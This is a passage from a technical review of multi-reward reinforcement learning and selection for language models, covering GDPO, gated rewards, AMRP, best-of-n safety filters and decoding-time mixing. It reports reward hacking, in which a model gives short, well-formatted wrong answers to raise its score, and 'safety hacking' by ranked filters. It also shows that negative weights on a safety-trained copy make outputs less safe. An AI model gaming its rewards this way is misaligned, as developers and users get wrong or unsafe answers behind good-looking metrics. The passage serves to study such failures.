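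*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, compared GDPO with GRPO on another tool-calling test, using three models. When the rewards were correctness and length, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO on two of the three models. When a format reward was added, GDPO was ahead by 7.6 and 3.8 points on two models and level on the third. Separate normalisation may matter more as more rewards compete, though the test covered only three models and the results varied by several points between runs.

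### When one reward drowns out another

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured how far one reward can dominate. They trained models on maths questions without an answer key, using two equally weighted rewards. One is the share of sampled answers that agree with the output's own answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. The other, self-certainty, is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens, and has a different scale.

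When Joarder and colleagues added the rewards before normalising, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement throughout training. When they normalised each reward separately, the two gradients were similar in size. They calculated each gradient from that reward's share of the advantage, so the ratio largely reflects the difference in spread between the two rewards.

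The effect on accuracy is better evidence that the imbalance matters. After 280 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 67.2% of a set of grade-school problems with separate normalisation and 46.5% without it. Letting self-certainty dominate training is also dangerous. A model trained on it alone ended up repeatedly announcing its first step without ever giving an answer, and its score fell to zero.

### Giving each reward to the tokens that earned it

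GDPO still applies the same advantage to every token of an output. If a tool call has the right inputs but lacks a required tag, the format penalty also applies to the correct inputs. Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, keeps GDPO's advantage for each reward but distributes it unevenly over the tokens.

To find the relevant tokens, the method runs a finished output through the model again with extra information in the prompt, such as the required format and the reference answer. It then repeats this with one reward's information removed. Where the removal changes the model's next-token probabilities most, the token is most relevant to that reward. With q for a token's relevance and q̄ for the output's average, the token's share of the advantage is

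(1 − β) + β × q / q̄.

Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.5, so half of each advantage stays evenly spread across the output. The shares average to one over the output, so the method changes where a reward acts but not how much it counts overall.

The main gain in tool calling was faster learning. After 10 training steps, the model produced the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO, but its final accuracy was close to GDPO's. The final gains were larger in tasks with more rewards. When models wrote database queries under three rewards, average accuracy rose by 1.3 points for one model and 1.6 for another. When each prompt had five to thirteen constraints, each with its own reward, accuracy on a test with unfamiliar constraints rose by 2.4 and 3.2 points.

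In the database task, Zhai and colleagues also shuffled the shares at random among the tokens of each output, and the gain disappeared. This is good evidence that it mattered which tokens received which shares. The method made each training step 10% to 20% slower. It can't help with a reward such as length, which has no particular tokens to credit.

### Dropping outputs whose rewards disagree

Two rewards can also cancel within a single output, if it is above average on one and below average on the other. In *GD2PO*, Liu and colleagues remove such outputs from the update. The strict version drops any output whose advantages have opposite signs, treating zero as neutral. The milder version calculates

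|w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ| / (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

which is 1 when all the rewards agree and 0 when they cancel completely, and drops outputs at or below a threshold, usually 0.8. Both versions then reduce each prompt's influence in proportion to the share of outputs dropped.

In the car-theft group, A is above average on safety and below average on helpfulness, and C is the reverse. Both versions drop A and C and keep B, the middle response, which has a negative advantage. The group therefore only trains the model to produce B less often. Because the filter removes outputs that gain on one reward by giving up another, the trade-off has little direct influence on training.

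Discarding outputs may be harmless when conflicts between rewards are temporary. In the tool-calling runs, conflicts often faded as training went on, though for some models they lasted longer or peaked late. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training, so the filter kept discarding outputs.

The reported benefits are modest. With two rewards, the strict version raised tool-calling accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the better of GRPO and GDPO on three models, while the standard deviation between runs was about 1 to 6 points. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 5.76 to 5.81 for one model and from 5.60 to 5.70 for another. These scores came from the same reward models that supplied the training rewards.

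### A separate policy for each reward

PRISM, Liang and colleagues' method, which mixes one sub-policy per reward with one for failures, doesn't add the rewards' advantages together. Each reward's sub-policy learns from an advantage calculated from that reward alone, so a reward with a wide spread can't shrink another's share. The sub-policies share one network, each with its own learned prefix, and training the failure sub-policy changes only its prefix.

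The mixture is a weighted sum of the sub-policies' logits, the raw scores that they give to each possible next token:

combined logit = α₁ℓ₁ + … + αₙℓₙ − γℓ₋.

Here ℓ_k is the logit from the sub-policy for reward k, ℓ₋ is the logit from the failure sub-policy, and the sum of the α weights, minus γ, is 1. In a test with three rewards, Liang and colleagues gave one sub-policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, format compliance and reasoning length were each highest when the matching sub-policy had the largest weight. The weights therefore steer the model in the intended direction, but they don't measure influence exactly, because a sub-policy with widely spread logits affects the output more than one with the same weight but more closely spaced logits.

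On science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored 62.7 overall with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO. Most of the difference came from format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format and 33% were correct, compared with 26% and 28% for GDPO. The reported scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B are 71.3 with PRISM and 63.3 with GDPO, but the 71.3 appears to be a mistake, because averaging PRISM's component scores by the method used for the other rows gives about 65.9. In tool calling, the two methods were about equally accurate by the scoring used in training, at 36.2% for PRISM and 36.4% for GDPO.

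### The same output in different company

Both GRPO and GDPO score an output relative to the other outputs the model sampled, so the training signal depends on those outputs even when the reward is fixed. With equal weights, response B always has a total reward of 1.2. When it is sampled alongside A and C, its GRPO advantage is −0.22, and training makes it less likely. If the model instead samples A, B and an unsafe response D (safety 0.3, helpfulness 0.4), B has the highest total and an advantage of 0.93.

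Under GRPO with a fixed reward, the output with the higher total of any two in a group always gets the higher advantage. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, the effect of the other outputs in the group averages out. Over many groups, the update points in the direction that raises the average reward, scaled by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, because each output is part of the mean it is compared with. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a distortion that doesn't average out, because it gives extra influence to groups whose totals are close together.

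Normalising each reward separately can reverse the order of two outputs when a third changes. In the group A, B and C, GDPO gives A a slightly higher advantage than C. If B is replaced with D, which is just as helpful but much less safe, the advantages before the batch step become −0.03 for A, 1.29 for C and −1.26 for D. D's low score widens the spread in safety, so A's lead over C on safety shrinks from 2 standard deviations to about 0.65. The advantages in the two groups therefore don't follow a single ranking of the outputs.

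The finished model doesn't see these groups when it answers a user, so a menu-dependent training signal doesn't by itself make the model's choices menu-dependent. But it does change what training aims for. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 and p_k is the model's probability of earning reward k on a given prompt. With large groups, and leaving aside the limit on update size, GDPO's update on that prompt follows the gradient of

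2w₁ arcsin √p₁ + … + 2wₙ arcsin √pₙ.

This function is steepest near 0 and 1. With equal weights, raising format compliance from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising correctness from 50% to 51%. How much one reward counts relative to another therefore depends on how often the model already earns each, and this changes during training.

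## Do trained models follow the weights, or satisfy the easiest reward first?

During training, the easier of two rewards often rises first, and moderate changes to its weight can leave the finished model almost unchanged. A model that maximised the weighted sum perfectly would also respond very little to some changes in the weights, so these observations are weaker evidence than they seem that the model satisfies the easiest reward whatever the weights are.

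### Length before correctness

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained three models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems with two rewards, each 0 or 1. A model received one reward for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem and a maximum response length of 8,000 tokens.

Before training, the models often exceeded the length limit. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, did so in 35% of its responses to MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and in 92% of its responses to the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again and the longest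 responses became much longer.

By the end of training, AIME accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. The share of AIME responses over the length limit had dropped to 6.5% with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO. GDPO therefore made the model's responses much shorter with almost no final loss of accuracy, although accuracy had fallen earlier in training.

The length reward is probably easier to earn because a model can get it on nearly every problem by writing less, while no single change in behavior makes its answers correct.

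### Changing the weight on length

Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, using the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. They also repeated the runs with a gated length reward, which the model received only if its answer was correct. The table lists AIME accuracy, then the share of responses over the limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of responses were over the limit.

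| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without the gate, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model went over the limit. AIME has 30 problems, so with 16 responses to each, 0.2% is one response and 2.1% is ten. Cutting the weight to 0.25 had a clearer effect, though the model still stayed within the limit about 95% of the time.

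Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a model often maximises a much easier reward regardless of its weight. There is another explanation, which they don't consider. Suppose that on some problem the model is right with probability p if it stays within the limit and with probability q if it goes over. Write w for the weight on length. Staying within the limit earns p + w on average, and going over earns q. Going over is therefore better only if

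q − p > w.

With w at 1, a perfect maximiser of the sum would never go over the limit, however much accuracy it lost, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. With w at 0.5, it would go over only where the extra length raised its chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, which is probably true of few problems. With w at 0.25, the gain has to exceed only 25 points, which is more plausible on hard problems. So if a model follows the weighted sum, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 should change its behaviour little, and lowering it to 0.25 should have a more visible effect.

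This simplified calculation assumes that training finds the best policy, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure p and q. GRPO and GDPO also rescale the rewards, which changes exactly how much of one offsets a loss in the other. But the sweep doesn't show that the model disregarded the weights, because a developer who gives brevity half the weight of correctness may be asking for much more brevity than they realise.

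### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

The gate had a much larger effect than any of the weights. With both weights at 1, it raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. For GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Correctness also fell only slightly at the start of training, because a short wrong answer no longer received any reward.

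It may seem odd that the gate matters so much, since it hardly changes the ranking of finished answers. For any w between 0 and 1, both formulas put correct short answers first, correct long ones second and wrong ones last. They differ only in that the plain sum ranks short wrong answers above long wrong ones, while the gate scores them equally. The difference shows up when the model doesn't know whether its answer will be correct. With the gate, staying within the limit earns p × (1 + w) on average, so going over is better if

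q > (1 + w) × p.

On a hard problem where p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, going over the limit earns more under the plain sum only if w is below 0.3. Under the gate, it earns more at every weight in the table, because even with w at 1 the short response earns only 0.4. On an easy problem where p is 0.9 and q is 0.95, the short response earns more under the gate at all four weights. The gate should therefore relax the limit on hard problems and keep it on easy ones. Consistent with this, the gated models with both weights at 1 went over the limit in 12% to 29% of AIME responses but only 1% to 3% of MATH responses.

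Liu and colleagues report that weights act more predictably after gating. This is clearly true for GRPO, whose share of AIME responses over the limit rises in fairly even steps from 29% to 51% as w falls from 1 to 0.25. It is less clear for GDPO, whose share jumps from 12% to 32% at the first step and then hardly changes. The accuracy gains are also uncertain, because 4.6 points on AIME is between one and two problems and the paper doesn't report how much the mathematics results vary across repeated runs. Across all five mathematics tests, the gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and left GRPO's at 68.3%.

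*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the same remedy for format. A model had been earning points for format while getting the problems wrong. The fix was to multiply the format score into the reward instead of adding it, so that a wrong answer scores badly even when it is well formatted.

However, if a model almost never gets the answer right, a gated reward is nearly always zero and provides little signal for training. In a related experiment in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a small model had to satisfy two constraints, one of them much easier at the start. With partial rewards, the model could learn both at a similar rate. With a binary reward, it sometimes learned both together and sometimes learned neither.

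### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a more dramatic failure in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. (This Yuan is not the first author of OpenAI's safe-completion paper.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, with three equally weighted rewards for correctness, use of the required format, and length. The length reward was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, where generation stopped.

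Between steps 35 and 40, the model started to write short, neatly formatted answers that were wrong. The average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length (the total minus accuracy) rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to two mechanisms:

- Profile aliasing. Adding the rewards gives the same total to different kinds of response. A correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1, and so does a wrong answer that satisfies only one of them.
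- Shortcut lock-in. Once short wrong answers dominate the samples, few groups contain a correct answer to learn from. If every problem were equally hard, a group of eight responses would contain no correct answer 9% of the time at the accuracy of step 35 and 47% of the time at that of step 40.

Aliasing, where different responses get the same total, can't explain much by itself, because any formula that combines three scores into one produces it. More importantly, a short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2, while a correct answer that fails on format and length scores 1, so this reward ranks the wrong answer higher rather than failing to distinguish the two.

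The hard stop makes the preference stronger. A response that reaches 3,000 tokens loses its length reward, and usually the other two as well, because it ends before the final answer and the closing tags. Suppose a serious attempt at a hard problem finishes within the limit 60% of the time, and 90% of the finished answers are correct. With equal weights of 1, it earns 0.6 × 2.9 = 1.74 on average. A quick guess in the right format earns 2 even when it is wrong, so it is the better choice for reward, although the serious attempt solves the problem 54% of the time.

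The final test scores suggest that training partly got stuck and partly found what the formula rewarded. The model trained with equal weights averaged 37.5 for accuracy, 94.4 for format and 94.2 for length, each out of 100. A comparison method that gives more weight to whichever rewards have recently improved most reached 51.2, 95.6 and 95.5. Because it did better on all three, a policy that scored higher under the equal-weight formula was available, and training with equal weights didn't find it. Some of the lost accuracy was therefore a failure of training, which is what lock-in would produce.

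The algorithm also affected accuracy. With the same equal weights, average accuracy was 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The untrained model scored 55.9. Yuan and colleagues also used ten times Nvidia's learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This may help explain why accuracy collapsed in five steps in their runs but only dipped in Nvidia's. The main results from Yuan and colleagues come from single runs.

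The same pattern appeared when models had to answer questions and cite their sources. On one set of long-answer questions, equal weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's citation score from 39 to 72 while its correctness score fell from 22 to 15. In one example, the correct answer, Rob Davies, was in the retrieved text, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry that never named him. In open-ended chat, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, equal weights improved all three.

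### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each reward it keeps a running average and computes three factors, which in the mathematics runs were:

1. Shortfall: ln(1 + exp(5 × (m − mᵢ))), where mᵢ is this reward's average and m is the mean of all the averages. It is large for a reward that lags behind the others.
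2. Volatility: 1 plus the reward's standard deviation divided by its average.
3. Progress: ln(1 + exp(−5 × the recent change in mᵢ)). It is larger for a reward that is stagnant or falling.

AMRP multiplies the three factors and scales the results so that the weights average 1. At step 40, accuracy was at 0.09, and format and length were at about 0.94 each. If recent changes are ignored, these levels give accuracy a weight of about 2.9 and the other two about 0.06 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length would then score about 2.9, and a wrong answer that satisfies both would score about 0.13. In practice, the weights would start to shift long before the imbalance grew this large.

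| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for the others | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP raised average accuracy by 23 points over equal weights, but the format and length scores each fell from about 94 to about 70. It shifted the trade-off towards accuracy without removing it. The sum of the three scores was lower with AMRP (200) than with equal weights (226), so a developer who valued the three rewards equally would not choose it, though one who cared mainly about correct answers reasonably would. With a different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 15.9 to 18.6 with almost no loss in the other two scores.

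It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from adapting the weights and how much from giving accuracy more weight. Yuan and colleagues credit the adapting. Their fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 improved all three scores, so the weights clearly mattered, but under these weights a correct answer that fails on format and length only scores the same as a wrong one that satisfies both. A fairer test would fix the weights at the average values AMRP used. The default settings also gave the highest accuracy of the twelve combinations Yuan and colleagues tried on these tests, so 60.7 is probably a slight overestimate. The worst combination reached 54.5, still far above 37.5.

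### Other groups' results

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest independent check in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for correctness and length, and repeated each run two or three times. The length reward decreased as responses grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
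| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 856 |

In the GDPO run they plot, correctness improved substantially only once the length reward was close to its maximum, much as in Nvidia's runs. The models in the second and fourth rows wrote responses of about the same length, but one was 17 points more accurate. Neither shorter responses nor the weighted sum can therefore fully explain GRPO's low accuracy.

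Wang and colleagues' method starts from GDPO and multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of its possible range that the reward has reached and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ at 0.75, as in the run above, length counts about 18% as much as correctness when length has reached 0.95 and correctness 0.5. In a separate set of comparisons, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 cases but went over the length limit more often in 10 of 15. As with AMRP, part of the gain in accuracy came from easing the pressure on length.

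Models don't always learn format and length first. In *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained to call tools. Its correctness reward levelled off by steps 25 to 30, while its format reward stayed near zero and rose only afterwards. One likely reason is that correctness had six times the range of format, as in Nvidia's tool-calling runs. A model may first learn the reward with the widest spread, rather than the one a person would call easiest.

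The rewards don't always conflict either. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained a model to identify aircraft, cars, flowers and pets in photographs. The format reward levelled off early, but the model's reasoning became shorter while its accuracy improved. When they rewarded longer reasoning, accuracy fell. On a task like this, a model can learn brevity first without losing accuracy.

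All these experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. A more capable model might solve more problems within the limit, so the rewards would conflict less often. But they would still conflict on problems where extra reasoning makes a large difference.

### Learning in sequence and filtering in sequence

A policy could learn brevity in the first 100 steps, learn correctness over the next 400, and end up trading one against the other at a constant rate. So a learning curve on which the reward for length rises before the reward for correctness doesn't show that the finished model checks length first.

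To find out which rule describes the finished model, a researcher would need problems where length and correctness conflict by different amounts. For each problem, they could estimate p by stopping the model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and asking for an answer, and q by letting it continue. They could then see how often the model goes over the limit when left alone, and compare that with the gain, q − p:

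- If the model filters on length first, it stays within the limit however large the gain.
- If it follows a weighted sum, it starts to go over once the gain passes a certain size, about 25 points for a weight of 0.25.
- If it puts correctness first, it goes over whenever there is any gain.

A sharp drop in the number of responses just above 4,000 tokens wouldn't show which rule a model follows, because the length reward changes abruptly there and all three rules could produce such a drop.

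The published figures give only a hint. With a weight of 0.25 and no gate, Nvidia's GDPO model exceeded the length limit in 3.9% of AIME responses and 0.5% of MATH responses. The model might be using extra tokens where they help most, which would be evidence against a strict length filter. Equally, hard problems might take longer to write out, and the model might sometimes exceed the limit by mistake.

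The test also needs a model trained with a low enough weight on length. With a weight of 1 and no gate, a perfect maximiser of the sum and a perfect length filter would both give the most accurate response within the limit, so we couldn't tell them apart by their answers.

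## What happens when outputs are filtered or ranked after generation?

A program that selects among a model's finished outputs follows an explicit rule, but the result still depends on which outputs the model produced. The rule can also behave differently on a random sample of outputs than on the full set of possible outputs.

The usual method is best-of-n selection. A program draws n outputs for one prompt, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. If there are several reward components, the program needs a rule for combining them, such as a weighted sum, or a safety filter followed by a ranking on helpfulness.

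### Eight draws under four rules

Suppose a model answers the car-theft question with response A 5% of the time, B 15% and C 80%, and a program draws eight responses. If the selection rule is a fixed ranking, best-of-n returns a given response with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a single draw ranks no higher than that response and G is the chance that it ranks lower. The table gives rounded percentages.

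| Rule | A | B | C | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sum with six times as much weight on safety | 34% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Safety of at least 0.75, then helpfulness | 10% | 73% | 0% | 17% |
| Safety within 0.15 of the safest draw, then helpfulness | 10% | 23% | 66% | 0% |

No weighted sum selects B when all three responses are available, but the sum in the second row returns B half the time because eight draws include A only about a third of the time, and B ranks next. It returns C only when all eight draws are C, the only case where the fixed filter has no response to return. Both rules therefore exclude C whenever the draws include a safer response, and they differ mainly in how they choose between A and B.

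Ranking the responses that pass a filter also requires a score that distinguishes between them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which four candidates all get the judge's top score. The program then effectively picks one at random, with an expected quality of 0.74, although the best candidate has a quality of 0.90.

### When nothing passes

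In this example, one response in five passes the fixed filter, so the chance that eight draws all fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance that at least one of n draws succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each draw succeeds. The program would need 21 draws to bring the chance of an empty result below 1%.

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate. Suppose instead that the pass rate is 40% on half the prompts and zero on the other half. The average is still 20%, but eight draws now produce no passing response on 51% of prompts, and more draws barely reduce that share.

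When no response passes the safety filter, the answer depends on the fallback the developer chose. This happens 17% of the time for the car-theft question, and the program could then return either a response that failed the filter or a stock refusal. Users therefore can't predict what they will get from the cutoff alone. The program could also keep drawing until a response passes, which takes five draws on average at this pass rate but never ends on a prompt where nothing can pass.

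Drawing more outputs can also make the selected answers less accurate when the score is imperfect. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested best-of-n on grade-school mathematics with three models. As n grew, the score of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

### A cutoff set by the other draws

The relative cutoff in the last row of the table always returns an output, because the safest draw always passes. However, it returns C 66% of the time, because C passes unless A is also among the draws. So when the draws include both B and C, the user gets B if the model also wrote A and C otherwise, even though the user never sees A.

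The number of draws also matters. With 64 draws, A turns up 96% of the time, and the share of C falls from 66% to 4%. A developer who reduced the number of draws to save money would therefore also loosen the safety filter. Errors in the safety score can tighten the filter, since one response with a mistakenly high score raises the cutoff for all the others.

### Filters that make mistakes

A fixed filter can also make mistakes, and ranking the responses that pass can make those mistakes more common in the final output. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call it "safety hacking" when the program returns an unsafe response that passed the filter. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and get a higher reward than any safe response. The program will return one of them at least 63% of the time if it samples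 100 responses, and at least 99% of the time if it samples 500.

Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from three standard tests of harmful behaviour. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a different classifier judged whether the selected response was safe. With one reward model, Beaver, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one response per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%.

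The filter and the responses were the same for Beaver and Skywork, so the difference came from the ranking. With 256 draws, only 1.6% of selections were unsafe because no safe response had passed the filter. In another 11.7% of selections with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, a safe response had passed but ranked below the unsafe one selected. The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is harder to interpret because the percentages exclude cases where no response passed. More draws leave fewer such cases, so the two figures cover different mixtures of prompts.

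Wachi and colleagues also tested a ranking step that picks randomly among the passing responses, with a limited preference for higher rewards. They prove that this limits how far extra draws can amplify the filter's mistakes. But with Skywork and 256 draws, it selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than always choosing the top-ranked response did. If the reward model already ranks safe responses higher, weakening its influence can make the result less safe.

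### Ranking to meet an average limit

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proposes LARA, which ranks sampled responses by the weighted score from constrained training, r − λc (reward minus λ times harm). LARA chooses λ to meet a limit on average harm. It samples several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and uses them to estimate how much harm the optimal policy would cause at different values of λ. The estimate falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value that just meets the limit.

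This λ corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem for the optimal policy under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The paper says the same is true for best-of-n, but best-of-n only roughly approximates that policy. With n at 1, for example, the program returns whatever the model wrote, and λ has no effect. A developer who needs the limit to hold would have to measure average harm at the n they use.

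### Combining objectives during generation

A program can also apply several objectives before an output is complete, by changing the probabilities of the next token. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduced a method called multi-objective decoding, or MOD. Developers first train a separate copy of the model for each objective. At each step, the program then picks the token with the highest value of

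π₁(token)^w₁ × … × πₙ(token)^wₙ,

where πᵢ is the probability from copy i and wᵢ is the weight on its objective. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum of logits, the same kind of mixture that PRISM uses.

The rule follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If copy i is optimal for reward rᵢ, it gives each whole output a probability proportional to π₀ exp(rᵢ/β), where π₀ is the starting model's probability. When the weights add up to 1, multiplying the copies together gives

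π₀ exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β),

up to a constant. This is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the rewards, so developers can change the weights without training again. The derivation covers whole outputs, however, and MOD chooses one token at a time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may make the results worse.

A single copy can nearly rule out a token, even though the rule is a weighted sum of logits. Suppose a copy trained for helpfulness gives a token a probability of 0.9 and a copy trained for safety gives it 0.001. With equal weights of 0.5, the token scores √(0.9 × 0.001) = 0.03. A token that both copies give a probability of 0.1 scores 0.1, so it ranks higher.

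Shi and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the three objectives weighted equally, multi-objective decoding (MOD) earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the copies' parameters into one model. MOD did worse than a model trained directly on a weighted sum of rewards when the objectives were harmlessness and humour.

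Another experiment combined a coding model with two larger chat models, and the weights mattered a great deal:

| Model or mixture | Coding | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33 | 5 |
| First chat model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Second chat model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| MOD, nearly equal weights | 22.0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
| MOD, weights 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 | 45.1 | 44 | 0.58 |

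A mixture of the three models' probabilities was worse at coding than any of the models alone when the weights were nearly equal, but better than all of them when the coding model had a weight of 0.75. Because mixing probabilities doesn't just average the models' abilities, a developer has to test each set of weights.

The weights can also be negative. Shi and colleagues combined a copy trained on comparisons of general quality with one trained on comparisons of safety. Changing the weights from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture enthusiastically answered a question about burning down a house. Anyone who controls the weights can therefore use a copy trained for safety to make outputs less safe.

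Other methods adjust one model's logits instead of mixing several models. *SyRuP* (2026), designed to make models follow the developer's instructions more closely, adds two weighted terms to the logit of each plausible token. One is a learned reward, and the other measures how much those instructions raise or lower that logit.

### Thresholds during generation

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that some objectives only need to be met to an acceptable level. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward while keeping others at or above minimum levels. The idea comes from Simon's satisficing, but SITAlign maximises the main reward instead of stopping at the first acceptable option.

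At each step, SITAlign samples completions for each of ten candidate tokens and estimates their average final score on every reward. It then estimates a weight for each reward that has a minimum level and raises the probability of tokens with a high weighted sum of scores. The weights change from token to token, depending on how hard the minimum levels are to meet.

SITAlign applies the minimum to the average over possible next tokens, so it doesn't discard every token that falls below the minimum. The weights are also approximate, so even the average may fall below it.

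For harmlessness, the paper suggests a minimum score of −12, based on a test of a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. The researchers sampled responses from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or above to be harmless. This supports the idea that higher scores bring little further benefit, but up to a tenth of the responses above the cutoff may be harmful.

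In the main comparison, GPT-4 rated each method's responses against those of a baseline model. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's. SITAlign also met its target of a 50% rate on harmlessness, but MOD did better on that measure. The fairest comparison would adjust MOD's weights so that both methods were equally harmless. Without that, it is hard to say how much of SITAlign's lead on helpfulness comes from using a threshold and how much from requiring less harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its responses less helpful, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

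### Fine-tuning on the selected outputs

Developers often fine-tune a model on outputs that passed a filter so that it produces similar outputs without the filter. If a fraction q of the model's outputs pass, a passing output y with original probability π(y) has probability π(y)/q after filtering, and every other output has probability zero. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula for fine-tuning on correct answers, where q is the model's accuracy on the problem.

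For the car-theft question, a cutoff of 0.75 leaves 25% A and 75% B. If the program instead keeps only the most helpful passing response from each set of eight draws, the data contain about 13% A and 87% B. A model that learned either distribution perfectly would never write C on this prompt, and it wouldn't need a safety score or a cutoff to avoid it.

The data also don't identify the filter. Any cutoff above 0.7 and up to 0.8 would produce the same examples, as would a length limit if C were the only long response. The fine-tuned model might therefore learn to give short overviews even when a detailed answer would be safe. It could also still write something like C, because a language model normally gives every token at least a small probability. Catching that response would require running the filter again.

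The training data also needs a fallback for prompts where no output passed the filter. Otherwise, the model gets no examples for the prompts it handles worst. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) deals with this by having the model rewrite a reference response in its own words. On mathematics problems, the method trains the model on the rewritten version if its final answer matches the reference, and on the original otherwise.

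Some developers plan to keep best-of-n running after training, which changes what the model needs to learn. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the model then needs only one good response among its n draws, so its responses can stay varied. If half its responses pass a filter, eight draws include at least one that passes 99.6% of the time, and further training gains little by raising the pass rate. Without the selection program, half of the same model's responses would fail.

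## How can the selection rule be inferred from behaviour?

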